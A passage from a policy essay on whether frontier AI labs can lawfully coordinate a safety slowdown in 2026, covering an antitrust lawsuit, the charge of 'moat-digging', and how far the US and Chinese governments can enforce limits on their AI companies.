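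Laboratories were already worried in 2025 about whether the law allowed them to cooperate on safety, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation were legal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause. Within about a week of the September announcements, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The subscribers said they did not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

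The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat" is business slang for a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree to develop products more slowly may also be agreeing to compete less. A government-imposed limit would avoid much of the legal problem and would also apply to companies that had not volunteered.

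### Who controls the laboratories?

Putnam's involuntary defection occurs when a government wants a deal but can't get enough domestic support for it. The United States in 2026 was closer to the reverse, since company leaders asked for a slowdown and the president resisted. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In June, Amodei had urged the government to go beyond Trump's executive order on AI and require tests for risks such as loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Some U.S. states have passed their own safety laws, though a state can't negotiate a limit with Beijing. The legislators behind three of these laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety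 Laws* (2026).

Beijing has more power over its companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a share sale worth more than $34 billion by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Few AI companies could expect to profit from openly defying a government willing to do that. But even a large penalty deters secret breaches only if the government has a fair chance of detecting them.

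China's formal rules also cover deployment better than research. Since August 2023, companies have had to register many generative AI services with regulators and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The rules exempt research and development that a company keeps to itself, which could include a large training run or automated self-improvement.

China also has more companies to watch. If four American laboratories each had a 3 percent chance of breaking a limit in a given year, and 24 Chinese laboratories each had a 0.5 percent chance, each country would have about an 11 percent chance of at least one breach.

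Even then, the two governments might not get the same benefit of the doubt. Americans who believe that Beijing closely controls its companies would tend to read a Chinese breach as official policy, as in the first row of the earlier table. Washington could more plausibly blame a disobedient company, but Beijing would have more reason to doubt that Washington could make American companies keep its promises.
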